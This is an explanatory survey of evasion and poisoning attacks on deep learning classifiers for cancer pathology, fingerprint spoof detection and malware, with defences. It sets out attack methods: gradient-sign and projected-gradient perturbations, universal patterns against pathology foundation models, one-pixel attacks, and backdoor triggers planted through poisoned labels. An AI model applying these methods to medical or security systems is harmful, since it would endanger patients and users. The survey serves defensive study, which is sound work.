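# Poisoning and evasion attacks on deep learning models in medicine, fingerprint security and malware detection

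## How these models learn, and where an attacker can interfere

Poisoning and evasion attacks are two ways to make a machine-learning model give wrong answers. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data a model learns from so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

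Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving the message readable. The field drew far more attention after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that image-recognition networks misclassify pictures after changes almost too small to see. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

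### Three classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A deep classifier does this through many successive layers of calculation.

To see whether breast cancer has spread, doctors first check the lymph nodes near the tumour. A pathologist examines thin, stained slices of a node under a microscope, which is slow, and small deposits of cancer are easy to miss. Scanners can turn each slice into an image of about 10 billion pixels. This is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts the image into tiles. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models used on data from new places, the network classifies each tile of 96 × 96 pixels by whether it contains tumour.

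A spoof detector distinguishes live fingers from fake prints, or spoofs, presented to a fingerprint sensor. A separate program compares the print with the owner's stored record. In *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Fingerprint Biometrics*, Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues (2023) distinguish detectors that need extra hardware, for example to measure sweat or blood pressure, from software that works on the ordinary sensor image. Recent software detectors are often neural networks that process small patches of the print. Much of their training data comes from the LivDet competitions, which have released more than 20,000 images of fake fingerprints.

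A malware classifier takes a file and returns a score, say from 0 for harmless to 1 for malicious. It may use the file's contents or a record of what the program does when it runs. The security product blocks files that score above a threshold.

### Training

Training starts from a list of examples, each a pair (x, y). For a tissue tile, x is the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, 27,648 numbers in all, and y is the label, which is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal. The network is a long formula f that turns x into p, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability of tumour. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, together written w.

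A loss function measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice for two classes, cross-entropy, equals −log p for a tumour tile and −log(1 − p) for a normal one. A tumour tile that gets p = 0.9 costs 0.11, and the same tile at p = 0.1 costs 2.30. Training searches for the w that makes the average loss L(w) small. The gradient, ∇L(w), gives for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, so the program moves each parameter a small step the other way:

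w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from one small batch of examples at a time. The tissue classifier in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) was trained with batches of 32 tiles and an η of 0.001. Training went through 302,436 tiles ten times, which took roughly 94,500 steps.

Poisoning works because this procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true or where the examples came from. Evasion uses the same arithmetic to change the input instead of the model. A program can calculate the gradient for the pixels as easily as for the parameters, and the result shows which small changes to a tile would raise the loss most.

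Two network designs matter for images. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs, and later layers combine the responses, building edges into textures and textures into shapes such as the outline of a cell nucleus. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every list with a weighted mix of the others. The network computes the mixing weights from the patches themselves, a step called attention, which lets distant parts of the image affect one another from the first layer on.

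Many pathology groups now reuse a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that serves as the basis for many tasks, instead of training a network from scratch. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested foundation models including UNI, a vision transformer trained on about 100,000 slides. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve foundation models consistently handled eleven clinically realistic kinds of image change better than older convolutional networks did. Those changes were not chosen to defeat a particular model, so the result does not show how foundation models perform under attack.

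### From glass slide to running model

The tissue tiles come from 50 slides in CAMELYON, a public collection of lymph-node slides. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) describe the collection in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. They gathered 1,399 slides from five Dutch medical centres, digitised them on three makes of scanner and took the first labels from the hospitals' pathology reports. For the 50 slides used here, ten from each centre, a small group that included a pathologist, a technician and a doctoral student outlined every metastasis (a deposit of spread cancer), and a second person checked the outlines. Under the rule given in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a tile counts as tumour if any pixel in its central 32 × 32 square is marked as tumour.

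The team then put the collection on Google Drive and on BaiduPan, a Chinese equivalent, and more than 1,000 registered users had accessed it by 2018. Others made further copies from these. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* used a copy from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, because the official download server for the tiles could not be reached. It reports that the number of tiles in each part matched the official figures. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with this copy, but counting the tiles would not reveal an altered file.

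After the network is trained and deployed, a hospital scans a new slide, software cuts the image into tiles, the network scores each tile, and a pathologist sees the result.

Poisoning can happen at any point before training ends. A contributing hospital could supply altered images, an annotator could relabel many tiles at once by moving an outline, or an intruder could replace the files on a download site. Poisoning can also happen later if the developer retrains the model on data from daily use. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) includes this retraining loop in its general map of an AI system. Evasion happens after training, somewhere between the patient's tissue and the network's input, for instance in the stored image file.

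With malware, attackers can reach the training data much more easily, without breaking into any system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that attackers can submit files to the platforms that collect threats, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label them. Fingerprint spoofers control what they press on the sensor, but the public training images come from laboratories and competitions.

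### Exact definitions, and what falls outside them

In an evasion attack, the parameters w stay fixed. The attacker looks for a change to the input, called the perturbation δ, that maximizes the loss of f(x + δ) against the true label y without changing any pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The value of ε depends on the brightness scale. An ε of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale is about 0.031 on a 0–1 scale.

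A poisoning attack changes the model's parameters through its training data. The attacker adds or alters a set of training examples P, and the developer trains on the mixture and obtains parameters w(P). The attacker wants the P that makes the resulting model err in the desired way. Finding it is harder than computing an evasion attack, since in principle every candidate P requires a new training run. A backdoor is a hidden rule that the model learns from poisoned data and that a particular pattern in the input later activates, so the attacker must interfere both during training and when the model is used. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" more broadly, for any attack during training, and call tampering with the parameters themselves "model poisoning".

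Accidental label errors can look like poisoning in the data, but nobody chose them for their effect. The CAMELYON team corrected three slide labels after checking where the best algorithms disagreed with the labels. Six years later, Ling and colleagues rechecked the collection, corrected more labels and outlines, and removed 49 slides for blur, poor staining, traces of treatment and similar faults. Researchers still use the cleaned version, for example in *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026). Since accidental mistakes survived for years in this heavily used medical dataset, a few deliberate ones might too.

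Models also fail on unfamiliar data when no one is attacking them. The tissue classifier described above scored 96.6% on held-out tiles from its training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals it had no data from, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The main cause is probably differences in staining. Foundation models still have this problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites work by de Jong and colleagues, who could predict the hospital of origin with 93–99% accuracy from the output of nine of ten such models. Galbally and colleagues report that a fingerprint spoof detector's error rate can triple on spoof materials absent from its training. A spoofer who knows of this weakness can turn it into an attack by choosing such a material on purpose.

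In an experiment on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, deliberately chosen changes to the images harmed a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise did. Chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a 0–1 scale, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

An attacker can also steal information without causing wrong answers. They can copy a model by querying it, or work out from its behaviour whether a given patient's data helped to train it (membership inference).

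### Threat models

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which is set out in advance and defines what the attacker can do. Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and it helps to split capability into access and budget.

Attackers' goals differ mainly in whether they want to cause particular errors in a system that otherwise runs normally (an integrity violation) or to make the system useless for everyone (an availability violation). An attacker may also target either one person's scan or any scan.

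An attacker may know the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the final parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, which is rarely realistic but gives the defender a worst case. A black-box attacker cannot see the parameters and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Intermediate cases are called grey-box. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows something, since anyone can guess that an image classifier takes pixels and that a tumour classifier was trained on tumour data. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target. Transfer is not guaranteed. In the digit experiments, examples made for one model produced error rates on another from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

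Access means what the attacker can reach, which may be training examples, labels, inputs, or only the query interface. In *SoK*, their survey of healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that a patient can usually alter only the data they supply, whereas a clinician can also query the model and change its inputs.

The attacker's budget limits how much they can do with that access. For evasion, the budget is ε or a number of queries. For poisoning, it is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added. The application also imposes limits that the experimenter doesn't choose. Altered malware must still run and do its damage, and a spoof must pass as both the owner's print and a living finger.

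### Counting success

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the result the attacker wants. The counts below are invented for a test set of 500 tumour and 500 normal tiles, and an attacker who wants tumour tiles to pass as normal.

| Model | Tiles tested | Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
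| Ordinary | 1,000 untouched | 950 correct | Clean accuracy 95% |
| Ordinary | 470 tumour tiles, altered by evasion | 376 classed as normal | Attack success rate 80% |
| With backdoor | 1,000 untouched | 945 correct | Clean accuracy 94.5% |
| With backdoor | 460 tumour tiles, with the activating pattern | 437 classed as normal | Attack success rate 95% |

The attacked rows include only tumour tiles that the model classified correctly before the attack. If the evasion row included all 500 tumour tiles, the 30 that the ordinary model already missed would count as successes and raise the success rate to 81%. Published studies do not all count successes the same way. The backdoored model loses half a percentage point of clean accuracy, which someone running a routine test could easily attribute to chance. Poisoning meant to ruin the model altogether is easier to notice because clean accuracy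 falls as well.

Interpreting either measure requires knowing which error does the most harm. For the tissue classifier, it is a missed cancer. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) ranks false negatives as the highest clinical risk in this task. For the spoof detector, it is accepting a spoof, which lets a stranger in, and for the malware classifier, it is labelling a malicious file as harmless. Overall accuracy can be high even when a classifier makes these errors often. If one file in a hundred is malicious, a classifier that passes every file is 99% accurate.

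How a model combines tile results into a patient's diagnosis also affects how much an attacker must change. Under the simplest rule, a slide counts as cancerous if any of its tiles does. An attacker must then change the classification of every tumour tile to hide a cancer, but of only one tile to cause a false alarm.

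## Altered images and cancer classifiers

An image classifier combines thousands of pixel values into one score. An attacker can therefore change the score substantially by altering each value too slightly to notice.

### Why small changes flip a decision

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and reports tumour if the total is above zero. For example, a classifier might have 10,000 inputs on a 0–1 scale, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so together they add 1.0. A tile that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the estimated chance of tumour rises from 38% to 62%. To hide a tumour, the attacker makes the opposite changes.

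Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as far.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave this account. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a change of ε to each input, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. For a tissue tile with 27,648 inputs, the same weights and changes would move the score by almost 2.8. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like linear classifiers over short distances, because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and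 colleagues also thought their account explained why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained for the same task tend to arrive at similar weights.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels does the same job. The fast gradient sign method uses it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so nearly every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

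One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached similar losses nearly every time. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence, from handwritten digits and small photographs, doesn't prove this, but projected gradient descent became the standard test.

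Both formulas require white-box access, either to the target or to a substitute model.

### The case for transformers

Medical classifiers proved easy to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues used projected gradient descent to fool models that detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma.

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two main network designs on microscope slides. The researchers trained a convolutional network (ResNet) and a vision transformer to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients, and tested both on 249 patients from Aachen. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has a given subtype above a random patient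 who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Without an attack, ResNet and the transformer performed about equally well, scoring 0.960 and 0.958. Under projected gradient descent with ε = 0.0015 on a 0–1 scale, ResNet fell to 0.429 and the transformer to 0.827. This was the strongest of three settings, all of which changed the images far too little for an observer to see. Scores can fall below 0.5 because the attacker knows the right answer and pushes the model away from it. On a harder task, subtyping stomach cancer, the same attack lowered ResNet's score from 0.782 to 0.000, which means its ranking was completely reversed.

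A larger convolutional network with more pretraining was about as vulnerable as ResNet, so size and data alone don't explain the transformer's advantage. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer had smaller gradients. This fits the linear account, in which the same ε changes the score less when the gradient is smaller. They advised developers of pathology products to use transformers for their inherent protection.

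Their own results included one exception, an attack called AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. It changed the transformer's answer on 45% to 62% of tiles, depending on the attack's strength. *AMGAA*, a 2026 paper on attacking vision transformers, describes their general advantage as controversial and cites other research in which changes concentrated on a few image patches harmed transformers more than convolutional networks.

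### One pattern for every image

The attacks above compute new noise for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single fixed pattern could fool a network on most images. With an ε of 10 on the 0–255 scale, their patterns changed the answers of six photo-recognition networks on 78% to 94% of new pictures. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also fooled the other five more than half the time.

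Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, brought the idea to pathology. They attacked seven foundation models, all of them vision transformers. Such a model turns a tile into a list of numbers, called features, and a small linear classifier reads the tissue type from the list. Wang and colleagues looked for a pattern p that would make the features of the altered tile, f(x + p), as unlike the original features f(x) as possible. They measured likeness by cosine similarity:

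f(x) · f(x + p) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + p)‖)

This measure equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A version of projected gradient descent lowered it across 900 tiles of bowel tissue. The search did not use the final classifier, so the damage was not tied to one diagnosis. To keep the pattern from depending on one model's quirks, the search also hid random parts of the pattern at each step and ignored gradients through the attention calculation. The search took about 13 minutes on a desktop computer.

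The pattern cut the accuracy of UNI2-h, a successor to the UNI model, from 97.37% to 12.27% on new tiles of nine tissue types, where guessing gives about 11%. Wang and colleagues made the pattern using only UNI2-h, but it also reduced the accuracy of Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and of Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. On a collection of lung and colon images, the same pattern lowered the accuracy of two convolutional networks, KimiaNet from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO from 83.14% to 20.01%. Random noise within the same size limit had a negligible effect on the foundation models.

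Noise tailored to individual tiles reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 0% on those tiles but did not work on others, where accuracy remained at 95%. A universal pattern is slightly weaker, but the attacker doesn't need to see the patient's image beforehand.

Up close, the pattern looks like scattered cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues suggest that it transfers because every pathology model relies heavily on nuclei, so false ones disrupt them all. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the finished pattern and did not test it separately. They also conclude that proprietary diagnostic systems are vulnerable to the same attack, which goes beyond their evidence because all seven foundation models are publicly downloadable and similar in design. A commercial product built on one of these models is probably at risk, but the results don't show whether a product built differently would be.

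### Two budgets on one scale

Much of the apparent contradiction between the 2022 advice to rely on transformers and the 2026 collapse of UNI2-h comes from the size of the changes to the images. Wang and colleagues used an ε of 20 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.078 on the 0–1 scale, about 52 times the 0.0015 used in the kidney-cancer attack.

| Change to each pixel | ε, 0–1 scale | ε, 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
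| Kidney-cancer attack, strongest of the three small settings | 0.0015 | 0.4 |
| Smallest step an ordinary image file can store | 0.0039 | 1 |
| Universal patterns for photographs | 0.039 | 10 |
| Universal pattern for pathology models | 0.078 | 20 |
| Kidney-cancer attack, extra test | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| One observer's detection threshold, noise made on a transformer | 0.13 | 33 |
| The same observer's threshold, noise made on ResNet | 0.19 | 48 |

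Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested a larger perturbation. At ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, projected gradient descent changed the transformer's answer on 61% of tiles and ResNet's on 64%, compared with 14% and 50% at ε = 0.0015. They gave the larger perturbation little weight because they considered it to be at the threshold of human perception. The transformer's advantage was therefore real for very small changes but had almost vanished by 0.1. The two studies also used different models, attacks and measures, but their results are compatible. The advice to prefer transformers fails against an attacker who can make the larger change.

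An attack with the small budget may not survive being saved as an image file. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary digital images discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If the kidney-cancer budgets are on a 0–1 scale, as their values suggest, the strongest of the three small settings moves a pixel by less than half of one such step, so rounding to the nearest step when saving the tile would erase the attack. The attack would then work only for someone who can feed decimal values straight into the network after the software has opened the file, and a person with that much access has simpler options.

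It is less clear whether people would notice a change of 20 steps. The thresholds in the table come from one doctor who looked at three tiles with noise of 50 different strengths, and by those thresholds the universal pattern would go unnoticed. But the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that a distortion of 4%, about 10 steps, is often slightly visible. Wang and colleagues describe their altered bowel tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but report "clear visual perturbations" when they added the same pattern to images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive.

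ε is a crude measure of how visible a change is to people. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which changes many pixel values a great deal but which hardly anyone would notice. The universal pathology pattern is probably barely visible, so that it shows in some tissue but not in other tissue. Confirming this would require a test in which several pathologists read slides at their normal pace.

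### From tiles to whole slides

A universal pattern did much less damage at the level of the whole slide, which is what a diagnosis depends on. Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, a model that combines the features of a slide's tiles and answers questions about the patient's disease. They made a new pattern to attack the part of SlideChat that reads the tiles. Adding it to the tiles lowered overall accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%.

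Accuracy fell more on some tasks. It dropped from 79.3% to 60.6% on oestrogen-receptor status, which helps to decide whether a breast cancer patient gets hormone treatment, and from 70.4% to 61.2% on progesterone-receptor status. Both losses are well above the overall figure, so accuracy on the remaining questions must have fallen by less than five points on average. Wang and colleagues write that the disruptions "accumulate" on the way to a slide-level answer. A five-point loss is weak evidence for that, although a model that starts at 54% also has less accuracy to lose.

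Combining tiles does not reliably protect a slide. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also averaged the predictions from each patient's tiles, and ResNet's performance still collapsed. Their attacker knew the model and computed separate noise for every tile, always pushing the prediction away from the true subtype. The universal pattern spreads its errors over many wrong answers, so they partly cancel when a model combines them. This difference is probably the main reason the results differ, though no experiment has compared the two kinds of noise on the same slide-level model.

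### Changing a single pixel

An attacker can also limit how many pixels are altered but not how much each one changes. Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, changed one of the 4,096 pixels in each tile taken from breast cancer slides. They attacked a publicly available IBM model that detects mitoses, or dividing cells, which indicate how fast a tumour is growing. In this black-box attack, a search program tried many positions and colours, recorded the model's score for each, and combined the most effective candidates into new ones.

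The reported success rate for one-pixel attacks on tiles showing mitosis (a dividing cell) is 91%, where success means pushing the score below 0.5. That figure counts 3,407 successes in 3,749 attempts and leaves out 1,594 attempts in which the search stalled at the start. Across all 5,343 mitosis tiles attacked, the success rate was 64%. For the opposite error, making normal tissue look like a mitosis, the reported rate is 84%, based on 205 attempts. Out of all 80,725 normal tiles, only 173 flipped, or 0.2%.

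The pixel was usually bright yellow, which stands out against pink and purple tissue. Korpihalkola and colleagues concede that it may be easy to spot and should be easy to defend against. The attack is more useful for showing how unstable the model was. Changing 0.02% of the picture lowered the model's median score from 0.96 to 0.14 on the mitosis tiles where the search began to make progress.

### Training on attacked images

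Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns and teaching it the right answers for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over w of the average, over all examples (x, y), of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the worst allowed perturbation for the current model. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these worst cases. In practice, the program runs projected gradient descent on each batch and then updates the parameters using the altered images. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because the model keeps changing, so a ten-step attack makes training require roughly ten times as much computation.

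If training brought the inner loss close to zero, no perturbation within ε could fool the model on the training examples. In practice, training falls well short of this. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% of small colour photographs.

The method worked very well for the tiny perturbations in the kidney-cancer study. The table gives the AUROC that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured, with ε on the 0–1 scale.

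| Model | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Adversarial training made more difference here than the choice of design. An adversarially trained ResNet beat the ordinary transformer at every attack strength, which further weakens the case for transformers as the remedy. The gain was smaller in practical terms on stomach cancer, where the trained ResNet reached 0.595 under the strongest of these attacks, far above 0.000 but not much better than guessing.

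The protection also did not extend far beyond the perturbation size used in training. At ε = 0.1, projected gradient descent changed the adversarially trained ResNet's classification on 72% of tiles, compared with 64% for the ordinary ResNet. AdvDrop, an attack not included in the training, was also slightly to considerably more effective against the adversarially trained ResNet than against the ordinary one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that the defence requires precise knowledge of the coming attack, which a hospital will rarely have.

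Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Learning Under Hybrid Perturbations for Robust Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Classification*, tried to cover more kinds of change at once. Their model separates cancerous from healthy blood cells. They widened the inner maximum to include rotating and shifting the picture:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ and s of L(w, Tₛ(x + δ), y) ]

Here Tₛ rotates and shifts the image by amounts s, and a second search looks for the most harmful amounts. Under the strongest combination, which was noise of 6 on the 0–255 scale with a half turn and a shift of 12 pixels, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 48.3%, no better than guessing. Not all of that drop reflects a weakness to subtle noise. Blood cells have no right way up, and the ordinary model had trained only on the original images, so a large rotation may have been enough to cause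 errors.

The model trained on both kinds of change kept roughly the same accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. However, it was less accurate overall, scoring 75.4%, or 77.6% when the network normalised clean and altered images separately. These figures appear to be for unaltered cells, on which the ordinary model scored 84.5%. Even at 77.6%, the gap of about seven points means about 130 extra mistakes on the 1,867 test cells. A clinic using the model would see extra mistakes like these even if nobody attacked it.

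To defend against universal patterns, Wang and colleagues propose adding their noise to the training images to "vaccinate" foundation models. An earlier result suggests this may help only modestly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on images carrying ten universal patterns, then computed a new pattern, which still fooled the network on 76% of images, down from 94%.

### Why blurring is a poor defence

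Much of the universal pattern is fine detail, so smoothing the image before the network processes it should help. When Wang and colleagues applied a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, the foundation models recovered most of their accuracy.

The filter removes fine detail in the tissue along with the detail the attacker added. Wang and colleagues expressed this loss of detail as numerical aperture, which limits how fine a detail a microscope lens can resolve. Their three filters corresponded to apertures of about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. By the standard optical formula, lenses with those apertures cannot separate points closer than roughly 3, 7 and 14 micrometres, respectively, in green light. The nucleus of a lymphocyte, a common white blood cell, is about 7 micrometres across. The mildest filter therefore blurs the texture inside nuclei, which pathologists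 use to recognise cancer, and the strongest merges neighbouring cells.

Blurring also fails when the attacker expects it. In an adaptive attack, Wang and colleagues included the filter in their search for a pattern, so that each step measured the pattern's effect after blurring. Even with blurring, the resulting pattern substantially reduced the accuracy of all seven foundation models, including six that they had not used in the search.

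By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers on stronger attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. A good result against an attack designed before the defence existed is therefore little evidence that the defence works. A recent proposal, "robustness tokens", did not achieve even that. These tokens are extra learned inputs meant to make a transformer's features more stable. With them, the accuracy of UNI2-h under the universal pattern rose only from 12.3% to 14.4%, and that of Prov-GigaPath dropped from 48.7% to 10.0%.

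Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate network trained to recognise altered tiles. The smaller of two versions detected 99.66% of them and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. A slide with 1,000 clean tiles would produce about 13 false alarms, but software could easily tell it from a slide with nearly all its tiles flagged. These figures are for noise made without regard to the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the search for effective noise, as with the filter.

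### Why not simply replace the slide?

Someone able to alter a slide file could swap in another patient's slide, add or remove a tumour, as researchers have done with CT scans, or edit the software's report. Gilmer and colleagues object to most research on small perturbations because attackers have easier options like these. That research often uses the example of a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car misreads, but knocking the sign over takes less skill and works every time. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case.

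Finlayson and colleagues had already argued that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same image under another name. Either check could catch a swapped image but would miss small added noise, which leaves the identifying features in place. The argument is weaker for tissue because a first biopsy has no earlier image to compare with, though a laboratory could compare the slide with others cut from the same piece.

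Whether an attacker does better to swap a slide or add noise depends on who looks at it. If a pathologist reads every slide, a swap misleads both the pathologist and the software. Noise misleads only the software, and the pathologist can still see the tumour, so their disagreement might reveal the attack. If software screens slides alone and people see only those it flags, noise has an advantage because anyone who reviews the case later will find the right patient's tissue and what looks like an ordinary software error.

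A universal pattern also scales better than swapping. An intruder at a point through which many images pass could add the same noise to all of them, without finding a believable replacement for each patient. Wang and colleagues list scanners, archives and upload portals as possible entry points, and suggest that someone could even etch a pattern into the glass, but they demonstrated none of these attacks. Their tests added the pattern to tiles after software had cut up the slide. An intruder working on the whole file would have to align the pattern with tiles that hadn't been cut yet, or find one that works without alignment. The pattern would also have to survive compression and colour correction. Fingerprint spoofers face a harder version of the same problem because their changes must pass through a physical sensor.

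The laboratory keeps the glass slide, so scanning it again would reveal whether someone had swapped the digital file or added noise to it. Wang and colleagues make rescanning the first step after any alarm.

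## Poisoned training data in medical image models

Rescanning a slide replaces an altered image with the true one, but a model trained on altered data may give wrong results even on unaltered images. Poisoning can also affect more patients than evasion, because tampering once before training ends can change the results for every patient whose scan the model later analyzes.

### The attacker's problem and the developer's

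Write D for the honest training examples and P for the poisoned ones. The developer trains on both:

w(P) = the w that minimises L(w; D and P together)

The attacker chooses P with that step in mind:

P = the set, within the attacker's budget, that minimises A(w(P))

Here A measures how far the trained model falls short of the attacker's goal. Wang and Luan (2026) describe poisoning in this two-level form in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*.

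Trying every candidate P is impractical, so published attacks either follow a simple rule, such as changing labels at random, or approximate the effect of P over a few training steps.

What A measures depends on the goal. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish three. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy across the board. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen cases, such as one patient's slide, without altering those cases when the model reads them. A backdoor attack causes errors on any input that carries the trigger. A backdoor is useful only while nobody suspects it, so the attacker also cares about clean accuracy. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, write the quantity to maximise as

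attack success rate + λ × clean accuracy

where λ sets how much success the attacker would trade for staying unnoticed.

An attacker can pursue any of these goals by altering the labels, the images or both. Some attackers also control the training itself, so they can change the loss function or choose the final parameters, and they hardly need to poison any data.

### Flipping labels

Label flipping changes the training labels but not the images. Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues were studying the poisoning of healthcare models by 2015. *Defending the Defender* cites work by Shanthini and colleagues, who found that wrong labels did more damage than measurement errors in three medical datasets.

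Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, illustrate poisoning with the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which pairs measurements from images of breast cells with a diagnosis of malignant or benign. The simplest attack changes some malignant labels (1) to benign (0). A targeted attack does this only for malignant cases with rare cell features, so that the model fails on that group. To plant a backdoor, the attacker inserts a combination of values into some records and labels them benign, and the model later treats that combination as a sign of a benign tumour. The paper gives these examples in words and symbols, without measured results.

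In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared flipping and backdoor attacks on the same data. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 others. For the flipping attack, they gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in one corner of randomly chosen images and labelled them all as zeros. The table shows the results when they poisoned 20% of the training images.

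| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, labels flipped | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

For logistic regression, label flipping lowered clean accuracy by seven points and the backdoor lowered it by a quarter of a point. With 2,000 test images, chance alone typically moves an accuracy near 90% by about 0.7 points, so nobody would notice the backdoor's effect. Label flipping shows up because it damages accuracy on clean images, which is what the test measures. The backdoor does its damage only on images with the white square, and the ordinary test set has none.

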